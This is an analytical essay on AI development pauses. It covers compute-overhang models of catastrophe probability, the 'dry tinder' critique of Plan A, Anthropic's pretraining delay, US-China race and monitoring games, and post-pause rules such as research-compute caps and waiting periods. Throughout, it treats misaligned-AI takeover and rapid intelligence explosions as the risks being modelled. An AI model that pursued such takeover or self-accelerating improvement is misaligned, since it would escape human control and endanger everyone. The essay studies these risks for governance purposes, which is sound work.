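The first term is the length of the pause multiplied by the monthly hazard of the model that the lab keeps. That hazard is 0.00235 at the start of the period, so a 12-month pause adds 0.0282. The second term is a reduction of 0.201, because the lab passes through every later level faster and spends less time with each dangerous model. Total hazard falls by about 0.173, and the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.72 percentage points, from 75 to about 70 percent.

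A later pause holds the lab at a more dangerous level. If a 12-month pause starts at month 12.8, waiting adds as much danger as the faster climb removes, and if it starts any later, waiting adds more. By month 12.8, the monthly state hazard has risen to roughly 0.022, almost ten times its initial value, although capability has covered only a third of its range.

In this model, a pause without any safety research helps only because of overhang. If compute did not grow, the lab would resume at its old speed, and a pause at the start would only add the 0.0282. The reply that a pause cuts investment in chips would then count against the pause, because with fewer new chips the lab would move past the dangerous levels more slowly.

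The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Gan assumed the square root, the tenfold help from AI and the even split between the two kinds of hazard. None of these figures is an estimate. Gan also cites lower figures for the overall danger from forecasters, who gave a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and from surveys of AI researchers, which had medians of 5 to 10 percent. If the danger without a pause were 25 percent and the rest of the model stayed the same, the one-year pause would lower it by about 2.7 percentage points.

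The figures also leave out safety research, the usual reason for pausing. In another version of the model, the lab moves its research compute to safety work for 12 months, starting at month 1.5, and then resumes at its full research share. The probability of catastrophe falls to 20 percent, so most of the benefit of a pause in this model comes from what researchers learn during it. But nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and Gan chose a value to fit another of the AI Futures Project's judgments.

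The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in a 2026 working paper, which Gan discusses, that a later pause can be worth more because stronger models make safety research more productive. In Gan's scenario, this changes the best time to pause only if early findings also go out of date. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time for a 12-month pause moves from the start to month 9.2. Bostrom also lists compute overhang among the ways a pause can backfire, and Gan's model shows what conditions that would require.

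### Does speed itself make each step more dangerous?

Gan assumes that a lab moving twice as fast faces twice as much step hazard each month for half as many months, which leaves the total unchanged. That is reasonable if the danger lies in the new model itself, but wrong if safety depends on having time to test each model, notice strange behaviour and fix it before building the next. In that case, doubling the speed might make each step twice as dangerous and so quadruple the monthly step hazard. Gan acknowledges that catching up faster could then add risk, and calls this "the overhang worry".

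The table below shows that the difference is large. It uses Gan's equations and the same growth in compute, with a pause at the start and no safety research during the pause. The last column changes only the assumption about speed.

| Length of pause | Time from restart to final level | Risk if speed does not affect the danger of each step | Risk if doubling the speed doubles the danger of each step |
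|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 75% | 75% |
| One year | 11.2 months | 70% | 78% |
| Three years | 3.6 months | 62% | 95% |

For the one-year pause, the two effects cancel out if doubling the speed roughly triples the monthly step hazard. The pause still helps if the hazard rises by less than that, but if it rises by more, the pause does harm unless researchers use the time to make AI safer.

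The row for three years makes the original assumption look doubtful, because it implies that going from automated programming to superhuman expertise in less than four months would be safer than taking 18 months. Few people who want a slower pace would accept that, since they want people to have time to check each model before building the next. Still, nobody knows how strongly danger depends on speed, and this probably varies with the kind of danger. For example, a fault that takes a month of testing to find matters more when progress is fast, while speed makes no difference to the danger from a fault that no test would find.

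### Dry tinder

The longest overhang that anyone has described in detail is in Plan A of *AI 2040*, a set of scenarios by the AI Futures Project. In Plan A, the United States and China agree to halt progress in AI software from about 2030, just before AI can rapidly improve itself. They keep building data centres, because bigger machines could make AI safer in other ways.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds huge wooden structures to study it. Under the plan, the world's compute grows about fivefold a year and is roughly 100 times larger by the start of 2033. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times as fast. If the deal failed in 2033, the explosion would run 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast as it would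 have without the plan, so one that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. By 2040, compute would have grown by another factor of 100, and the same explosion would take less than a day.

These figures depend heavily on how much research speeds up with compute. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, 100 times the compute would make research 10 times as fast. An explosion that would otherwise take a year would then take five weeks, which is slower than two weeks but still fast. The main difference between Gan's hopeful result and this warning is the length of the pause. Gan's lab waits a year and restarts at twice the speed, while under Plan A compute builds up for three to ten years.

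Unused algorithms would also accumulate during the pause. Plan A requires companies to publish new algorithms, and an international body decides which ones are too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the deal could start using all the banned algorithms almost immediately. Many more companies and countries than in 2030 would also own enough chips for a dangerous intelligence explosion.

The plan would guard against this by letting each country disable the other's computing power, which Forethought describes as central to it. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would work only while the other kept sending them permission. If either country broke the deal, the other would destroy the violator's data centres, so the stockpile would be gone before anybody could use it. This would work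 only if the other country noticed and responded very fast, because a delay of even a few days could give the intelligence explosion time to finish. The country responding must also be willing to lose its own data centres and much of its industry in return, and Forethought doubts this most.

The plan's other defence is that extra compute would let developers make AI more capable by running very large models that reason in readable text, instead of smaller models whose reasoning people can't follow. Forethought accepts that this is a big advantage, and says the plan's designers knew about the danger of stockpiling chips. It still leans towards doing the reverse at first, by stopping chip production and letting methods improve slowly. Governments could later build more data centres if that looked safer, but would find it much harder to destroy existing ones. The drawback is that methods leak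 to secret projects more easily than chips do.

How much the stockpile matters also depends on what would have happened without the plan. If an intelligence explosion in the 2030s would almost certainly have been fatal anyway, making it 25 times as fast hardly makes things worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented one, Plan A could cause the explosion it was meant to control. So someone who thinks the danger is moderate has more reason to fear overhang than someone who thinks it is extreme.

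### What would a halt to large training runs stop?

Gan's pause stops all capability research, and Plan A halts progress in software. A simpler rule would ban only very large training runs, which officials could probably detect more easily than a clever experiment. Whether capabilities would jump after such a ban depends first on how much they would rise during it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, 2026) that progress in algorithms has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A ban on training runs above that threshold would have allowed these models.

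A lower limit would block more models but still allow a lot of research. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then use reinforcement learning to teach it to write code, solve scientific problems and follow instructions. If officials banned only new pretraining runs, companies could still improve their existing models with reinforcement learning. They could also keep testing methods in small runs and collecting better data.

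Data may matter more than new model designs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models and training techniques made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency almost doubled every year. The largest of these runs used a ten-millionth of 10^26 operations. But the people who developed the methods and data may have learned from much bigger runs, so the experiment can't show that small runs alone would have been enough to develop them.

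Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because testing ideas also uses chips. A ban on only large runs would free chips for smaller experiments, so companies might find new methods faster than before and could combine them with the larger data centres once the ban ended. This kind of ban may therefore be the most likely to produce a jump, because it holds back the models that people can see while both kinds of overhang keep growing.

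Measuring the jump would be hard because progress has been uneven even without a pause. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures on how well its models predict a fixed set of the company's own code. Since early 2026, the prediction error has been falling about seven times as fast as it did between 2022 and 2025. Had a pause begun in January 2026 and ended a year later, the same acceleration might have appeared at the restart, and many people would have blamed the pause. Pretraining error also doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, so during a ban on large pretraining runs it could stay flat while models kept getting better at practical work.

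A ban on releasing models would produce a different kind of jump. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's new charts include three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. If a release ban ended while a company held such models, the capabilities available to the public could jump in a day without any new training. The company's researchers would see no jump because they would already have had the models.

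### Six weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic has started a small pause of its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay is meant to improve the model's security and its alignment, meaning how well it pursues the goals its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted the delay.

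Other research has continued during Anthropic's pretraining delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes a footnote in which Amodei says that smaller projects will let the company "make up some (but far from all) of the delay". The delay may last beyond January if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety. The company is moving more than 100 technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and similar work.

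Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, expects the delay to be much shorter than six weeks. In the group's model, the median delay to dangerous capabilities is two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks, and Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. In Gan's scenario, a lab that stopped all capability research for a year reached the final level about five months late, or 44 percent of the pause. The two models differ in many ways, but it makes sense that the share is smaller in the first, because a company that halts one training run and continues its experiments should make up more of the lost time than one that halts everything.

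Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The next Claude model may well arrive six weeks late, which matters to customers and competitors. Dangerous capabilities could still be delayed by only the estimated two to three days, because they may depend on several later models, which will benefit from experiments that Anthropic ran during the delay.

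Some readers doubt that the delay set Anthropic back. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, one asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks training them further anyway. Internal plans from before November would settle this by showing when the run was due to start. Another reader replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause.

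Developments from January will be only a weak test of overhang, because a large gain in the next model could come from six weeks of extra experiments, from added chips, or from the acceleration that was already under way. A better test would compare the methods in the planned November run with those in the run that finally started, using small test runs to measure how much the changes helped. Anthropic could do this itself, and the result would be one of the first direct measurements of how much overhang in methods builds up while a large training run is delayed.

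## Would rival companies and countries race as an AI pause ends?

Real companies and governments have rivals, unlike Gan's single lab, so the end of a pause could set off a race among them. Faster progress alone would not be proof of a race, since companies with spare chips and untried methods would speed up even without competitors. In a race, they would also hurry to be early, because that might win companies customers and investors, or give a government military power.

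### A lead that shrinks while both sides stand still

Suppose one country is six months ahead of another and stops. The follower closes the gap partly through its own research and partly by copying what the leader has already worked out. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), copying closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month and at first accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress. Copying slows as less remains to copy, so the follower takes 12 months to close the six-month gap.

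In the model, a mutual pause leaves the leader's advantage in capability unchanged but shortens the time a follower would need to close it, because compute keeps doubling every six months. A follower that secretly resumed research after one year of the pause would catch the leader in 8.61 months, and one that resumed after two years would take 5.74 months. If the follower relied only on its own research, its catch-up time would start at six months and fall to 1.7 months after two years, because more compute speeds up research but not copying.

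### Why start before the end?

Training in secret would violate the pause, but some preparation for a known end date would probably be legal, such as buying chips, collecting data and planning the first training run. Britain similarly ordered battleships before the naval treaties expired.

The obvious deterrent to cheating on a pause is that rivals will restart too. That threat weakens as the end approaches, because they will soon restart anyway. If inspectors catch a company cheating two months before the end, its rivals can restart only two months early.

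The gain from starting early also falls towards the end, but perhaps more slowly. Gan's simplest formula, which holds research speed constant, implies that with a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, a follower closes about 40 percent of the gap by starting three months early and about 70 percent by starting six months early. If each side expects the other to do this, each has a reason to start earlier still, and the pause could break down in its last months and then progressively earlier.

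### The agreement clock

Gan then asks how long two countries would choose to keep a pause planned to last 36 months. Each values its survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and expects half of that control if both pause or both advance. The assumed chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

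If both countries pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. If both race, each gets 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0. If one advances while the other pauses, the one that advances gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Without monitoring, each country therefore does better by advancing, whether or not the other pauses, although both would prefer a mutual pause to a race.

Monitoring can deter cheating, because a country that discovers it in time will restart development, which cuts the cheat's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32 percent. Discovery is timely if it comes before the follower has caught up, so a shorter catch-up time requires faster monitoring, which costs more. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it will not spend more than that on monitoring.

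| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost to each country of enough monitoring | Most each would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The cost passes 1.5 at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. From then on both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections, even though neither has broken the agreement.

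Better terms can postpone that date. If the agreement also requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify this, Gan estimates that the risk under cooperation would fall by about a third. That would make the pause worth more to both countries, so cooperation could last until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to month 31.8.

Month 31.8 marks the limit of the model, not a point at which the agreement would break down. By then only about four months of the pause remain, which is about how long the follower needs to catch up. After that date, the scheduled restart would come before a follower that cheated could catch up, and Gan's payoffs no longer apply. The model is therefore of little use for understanding the last months of a pause, when the threat to restart is weakest.

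### How firm are the dates?

Gan's values for survival and control aren't based on evidence, and he presents the monitoring costs as illustrative too. The dates change a lot when his inputs change. Cooperation lasts only until month 10.9 if a country needs two months to restart after it discovers cheating, or if compute doubles every three months instead of every six. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree to pause. They also never agree if the follower is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, since it could then catch up in 4.4 months from the start.

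The game also assumes much lower risks than the scenario it is based on, in which a race between the two countries ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. When Gan puts the scenario's own risks into the game, cooperation can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, the leading country considers a race so dangerous that it would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating by restarting, so its threat to restart doesn't deter cheating. In a version of the scenario with lower risks, a pause is worth less to both countries, and cooperation ends almost as soon as it begins.

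The direction of the result is more certain than any specific date. As long as compute grows while AI capabilities do not, each side has less and less time to respond to cheating. That time would stop shrinking if the pause also halted compute growth.

A leader that falls behind during a pause can also still win the race afterward. In Gan's calculation, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader. But the leader then restarts with far more compute and reaches the final level first, at month 39.6. The follower's own research is only 13 percent as fast as the leader's at the same capability, and once it is ahead it has nobody to copy. So the payoff for cheating makes sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a government could use it militarily before either side reaches the final level.

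### Three labs and one prize

Companies in the same country would face a similar problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs going through the same takeoff period as the single lab. Each chooses how much of its compute to spend on capability research. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. Otherwise, one of them wins a commercial prize, and arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds against that rival by 2.5.

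In the model, a lab deciding whether to wait another month weighs the full loss in its own chance of winning against only the danger to itself, which is a third of the danger its speed creates for the industry. Under a common rule, the labs slow down together, so no lab's chance of winning changes and the decision takes the whole danger into account.

| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
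|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Gan assumed that labs would spend half of their compute on capability research, then made the prize sensitive enough to speed for labs to choose that share. The model therefore shows how strong the incentive to be early would have to be to produce such a fast race, but it does not predict one. Neither the prize nor the danger labs ignore would be enough alone. Without the prize for speed, labs in the model would spend 0.33 percent of their compute on capability research. If each lab counted all of the danger it created but still competed for the prize, it would spend about 3 percent. The common rule is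 very slow partly because the payoffs leave out what labs would earn from customers along the way and how the public would benefit from having better AI sooner.

The labs in the model start level and have not just come out of a pause. But if a pause expired with no rule on speed, companies would face the same choice with more compute. One careful company could do little to change that. When one lab in the model adopts the slow common pace, its rivals slow down only partway, and the industry gets much less than the full reduction in risk.

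In Gan's model, safety rules without a speed limit would lower the risk of catastrophe, but labs would respond by racing harder. If each of the three labs had to use 25 percent of its compute for safety, they would put the rest into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia signed in September 2026, requires safety controls and audits but sets no penalties or speed limit. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race in his model, because each lab would still gain as much as before from speeding up.

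### When would a state rather stop?

Racing is not always in a country's interest. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when two states would prefer a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. Each state either pauses or races. Racing improves a state's chance of building superintelligence first, but a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the AI, which would harm both states.

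Much depends on the winner's advantage, W. At W = 1 the loser gets nothing, and at W = 0 it does as well as the winner. If P is a state's chance of winning when both pause, and the technology is fairly predictable, the state keeps to a mutual pause when the cost of catastrophe, C, satisfies

C ≥ 5.2 × W × (1 − P) − 1,

where the benefit of winning safely is 1.

In a winner-take-all contest between two equal states, a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 82 percent. It still does better by pausing if its loss from a catastrophe would be more than 1.6 times its gain from a safe win. If the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, the threshold drops to 0.8 times. States that expect to share the benefits of superintelligence therefore have reason to pause even when they would lose much less in a catastrophe.

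A state must fear catastrophe far more to pause while its rival races than to pause alongside it. With W = 1, the harm from catastrophe would have to exceed 8.9 times the benefit of a safe win. When that ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and each state's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Roussel and colleagues treat this as a problem of trust. A known end date would make it worse by giving each state a reason to expect the other to race.

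The formula also implies that losing a lead changes the incentives on both sides. Suppose the leader would have an 88 percent chance of winning if both states paused. The leader then keeps to a mutual pause even if a catastrophe would do it no extra harm, but the follower does so only if C is above about 3.6, because racing is its one real chance to win. If the two draw level, the threshold becomes 1.6 for both, so the follower is less tempted to race and the leader is more tempted. A pause that narrows the gap could therefore make a race more or less likely, depending on how much the two governments fear a catastrophe.

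Each state in this model chooses only once, so the model can't be used to study how a pause ends. Roussel and colleagues expect that if states could choose many times, a state would pause until further safety work was worth less to it than getting ahead of its rival. If so, the danger of a race would grow as safety researchers ran out of easy discoveries.

The paper also argues that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing open letters, polls, summits and new safety institutes. These are weak evidence of what a government would do if stopping might mean losing the lead. Two of the paper's seven contributors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely.

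### Would China gain from an American pause?

Many American officials and commentators think that China would gain from a pause. The Center for American Progress, a policy institute in Washington, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects even to a slowdown. Gan's model partly supports this worry. If the United States halted alone for more than a year, a follower six months behind would overtake it. This objection is weaker against a pause that China also keeps, and the Center for American Progress argues that it would be foolish not to test whether China is willing to talk.

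Amodei shares the fear of losing to China but has come to favor pacing AI development. 6abc's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI* reports his view that a pause would work only if all the relevant players, including geopolitical adversaries, agreed to it and others could verify it. He doubted that China would act responsibly. He has since argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that even an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for alignment research. He wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate first, with government support, and the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. Pacing removes one occasion for a race because there is no single day on which everyone restarts, but companies would still want to be first at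 whatever speed the rules allowed.

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think one or two years would be far too short. They believe making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead, so the United States probably needs a deal with China. They propose pausing before the talks, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If China still seemed determined to race, they think the United States should end its pause and also try to slow China down.

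If the talks fail under that plan, the United States would restart just when it had concluded that China was racing, and after losing some of its lead. By Gan's simplest formula, three months of halting alone would lose about 40 percent of that lead. A short, fixed limit on the talks would reduce the loss, but China could then wait for the deadline.

### Nine times the compute

How much the United States could safely give up depends on what its lead consists of. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by Forethought, argues that the American advantage is in compute, not a few months' lead in research. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this would make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. An American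 lab could therefore match a Chinese lab's research speed with a fraction of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers.

Parrack adds that the United States might lose little by slowing down. OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and more careful work might have avoided some of these delays. A slower pace would also give American labs time to protect their models, since a lead is of little use if China can steal the models overnight.

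This argument supports pacing, in which American labs keep doing research, and it applies less well to a full pause. Unused chips don't preserve a research lead during a pause, but they would help after it ends, when American labs could pull ahead again. That should make the end of a pause less frightening for the United States, but it gives China a reason to resume early or refuse to pause at all.

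The 3.5-to-1 ratio also depends on each country's compute remaining divided among its companies. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips in one project while American companies kept competing with each other. A single American lab would then have a much smaller advantage, or none, over the Chinese project. If export controls failed, the national ratio of nine to one would shrink too.

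Parrack's estimate also casts doubt on Gan's dates. If American research is 1.9 times as fast as Chinese research at equal capability, Chinese research runs at about 53 percent of American speed. Gan's main example uses 13 percent. Gan also tests followers that do more of their own research and less copying. When they research at 42 percent of the leader's speed, cooperation lasts only until month 2.5, and at 71 percent it never starts. So if Parrack is right about research speeds, a mutual pause would need much cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes.

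In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but questions how much the winner would gain. He asks how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances should count for so little. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, he is arguing that W is well below 1. If both governments believed that, they would have less reason to race when a pause ended, but if only one did, the other might still race.

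### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and China have agreed to talk about AI but have not announced a pause. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), published by ChinaTechNews.com. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release.

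Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. According to Bessent, one result was an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Before the Shenzhen meeting, officials expected the two presidents to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

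Neither government has announced inspections or limits on training runs or compute. A warning channel could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it carries only what a government chooses to report, so it would not reveal a secret training run. Inspectors would have to find such runs for Gan's agreement to hold. Shared testing methods could be more useful, because governments that measure capability the same way are less likely to disagree about whether a new model breaks the terms of a pause.

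## How could an AI pause end without a rush to train or release?

Several fisheries reopened calmly because officials had set each boat's share of the catch before fishing resumed. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a limit on how much compute each company may use for capability research once a pause ends. Such limits could slow a rush, but they would probably achieve less than catch quotas did in the halibut fishery.

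### How far does the fishery comparison go?

Officials can only estimate an AI model's capability, whereas they can weigh a catch of fish. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). To return progress to its old rate, officials would have to slow it by about a quarter if the low figure were right and by two-thirds if the high one were.

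The owner of a halibut quota could wait out a storm because nobody else could land those fish. A guaranteed amount of compute gives an AI company less protection. Several companies can reach the same capability, and a slow one can copy a fast one, but only one can be first to reach customers and investors. Guaranteed compute should therefore weaken a race without ending it.

Fishing quotas also work because officials can estimate how many fish a stock can lose each year and keep the total catch below that. Nobody knows how much capability research is safe. A company could stay within its share of compute and still build a dangerous model, and even one could harm people with no connection to the company. Dividing up compute only limits how fast companies move, so safety depends on what they do with the extra time.

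Compute is also an input to research, so capping it is more like limiting fishermen's days at sea than limiting their catch. AI companies would probably respond as fishermen do to limits on equipment, by putting more into what isn't restricted, in this case better methods and data. But officials can at least count chips, and *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that frontier AI relies on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments leverage.

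### Restarting at one eighth

AI Impacts argues that a limit on training leads to rapid progress later only if companies can largely catch up after the limit ends suddenly or someone evades it. Gan describes a way to restart training that would prevent companies from catching up.

The lab in Gan's scenario uses half of its compute for capability research, and its total compute quadruples during a one-year pause. If it uses one eighth for that research after the pause, it has exactly as much research compute as when the pause began, because 4 × 1/8 = 1/2. Total compute then keeps growing at the old rate, so if the lab keeps using one eighth, it repeats its original path a year late.

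| Share for capability research after a one-year pause | Research compute at restart, compared with the start of the pause | Time from restart to final level | Delay in reaching final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 4 times | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| One eighth | the same | 18 months | 12 months |

With compute doubling every six months, the right share after a pause of τ months is ½ × 2^(−τ/6). For a two-year pause, the share is 1/32, or about 3 percent.

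If safety research achieved nothing, repeating the old path would slightly raise the probability of catastrophe, from 75 to about 76 percent, because the lab would only have added a year with a mildly dangerous model. The benefit comes from using the compute that the lower share frees for safety research. If the lab devotes the whole pause to safety research and then gives it the remaining seven-eighths of compute, the probability falls to 2 percent, or to 8 percent if safety research is only 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes.

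However, customers would get nothing for 30 months under that plan. Gan's version that keeps the danger below a fixed monthly limit with the least loss to customers starts with 7.5 months of safety research. The lab then puts 21 percent of its compute into capability research, 40 percent into safety and 39 percent into serving customers. The probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, and customers lose about half the value of the service over two years but only 4 percent over five.

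The one-eighth figure also assumes that the lab finds no better methods during the pause. If it finds methods that make training three times as efficient, and this works like having three times the chips, the right share would be one twenty-fourth, or about 4 percent. A regulator who still allowed one eighth would let research run about 1.7 times as fast as on the original path. Even a perfect replay of that path would include its very fast ending, so it would prevent a surge caused by the pause but not the speed-up that AI itself brings.

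### Leaving a pause in steps

Lifland and colleagues suggest introducing rules in stages, starting with the easiest. The first is a stopgap pause, during which companies spend all their compute on serving customers. Governments then let training resume, but require companies to reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and safety, or to wait before using new models for research. A limit on risk comes last because it needs the most preparation. They think the US government could impose the pause almost at once, but they want companies to try out the later rules beforehand. They also warn that companies might build up training data during the pause, which would help them move faster when training resumes.

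### A cap on research compute

Larsen and Dean propose capping the share of compute a company may spend on capability research. In their illustration, a company cuts that research from 64 to 19 percent of its compute and uses most of the freed compute to serve customers. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

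A cap set as a fixed percentage of a company's compute allows more research as the company adds chips. If compute doubles every six months, it quadruples during a year-long pause, so a company that had used 60 percent of its compute for research would resume at its old speed under a 15 percent cap. After a two-year pause, the same cap would allow four times the old amount. A cap on the number of chips would avoid this, but officials would have to decide how fast to raise it.

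Some evidence suggests that compute is a good thing to limit. METR attributes 80 percent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company has a strong reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive, and that counting those chips lowers AI's share to less than half. In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so cutting research compute to a quarter would slow progress to about 54 percent of its previous speed if labour stayed the same. Gan's square-root relationship gives 50 percent. The true effect could be larger, because AI researchers also run on compute, so the cut would reduce labour too.

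To check compliance, each company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into capability work and other work, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify the totals. Each company would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects classed as other work. Larsen and Dean want these reports to go through a channel with penalties for false statements, such as financial disclosures.

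They worry most that companies would use unrecorded computing power or disguise capability research as other work. With extra safeguards, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all the company's compute, a company under a 15 percent cap could reach 21 percent. If research speed scales with the square root of compute, as Gan has it, the company's research would be about 18 percent faster than the rules intended.

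Such reports would be useful under almost any rule. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a company could break nearly all limits on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety

A cap lets companies choose how to use the compute it frees, while minimum shares specify where that compute must go. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies use at least 70 percent of their compute for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research.

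Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since many projects are both. Lifland and colleagues would therefore have companies publish the code and results of their safety work, with some exceptions. A company that used its safety compute to advance capabilities would then pay for all of the work but share the benefit with its competitors. But researchers might keep their newest methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to the newest models. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start the minimum share of compute for safety at about 5 percent and raise it once the publishing rules worked.

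Companies could also cheat on the customer minimum by having a customer use their models to produce training data and then buying the data back. Lifland and colleagues would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on customer data.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research, which also hurts customers by making them wait longer for better models. In the main scenario, taking it from customers and doing most of the safety work early lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any capability. The best rule tested that also cut capability research lowered the probability by at most about one more percentage point for the same loss of service. On those assumptions, extra safety work could make a restart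 much less dangerous even without slowing it down.

All of this depends on safety research working. Gan's version of the minimum shares gives capability research 7.7 percent of compute and safety 25 percent, and ends the takeoff period a year later. If safety research achieves nothing, these rules raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab spends longer with each dangerous model.

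### Waiting periods

Amodei favours a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. As Lifland quotes the proposal, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version as an experiment. Auditors would have to examine what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research.

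Lifland estimates how long such waits would delay both the full automation of AI research and the arrival of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate the delay to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

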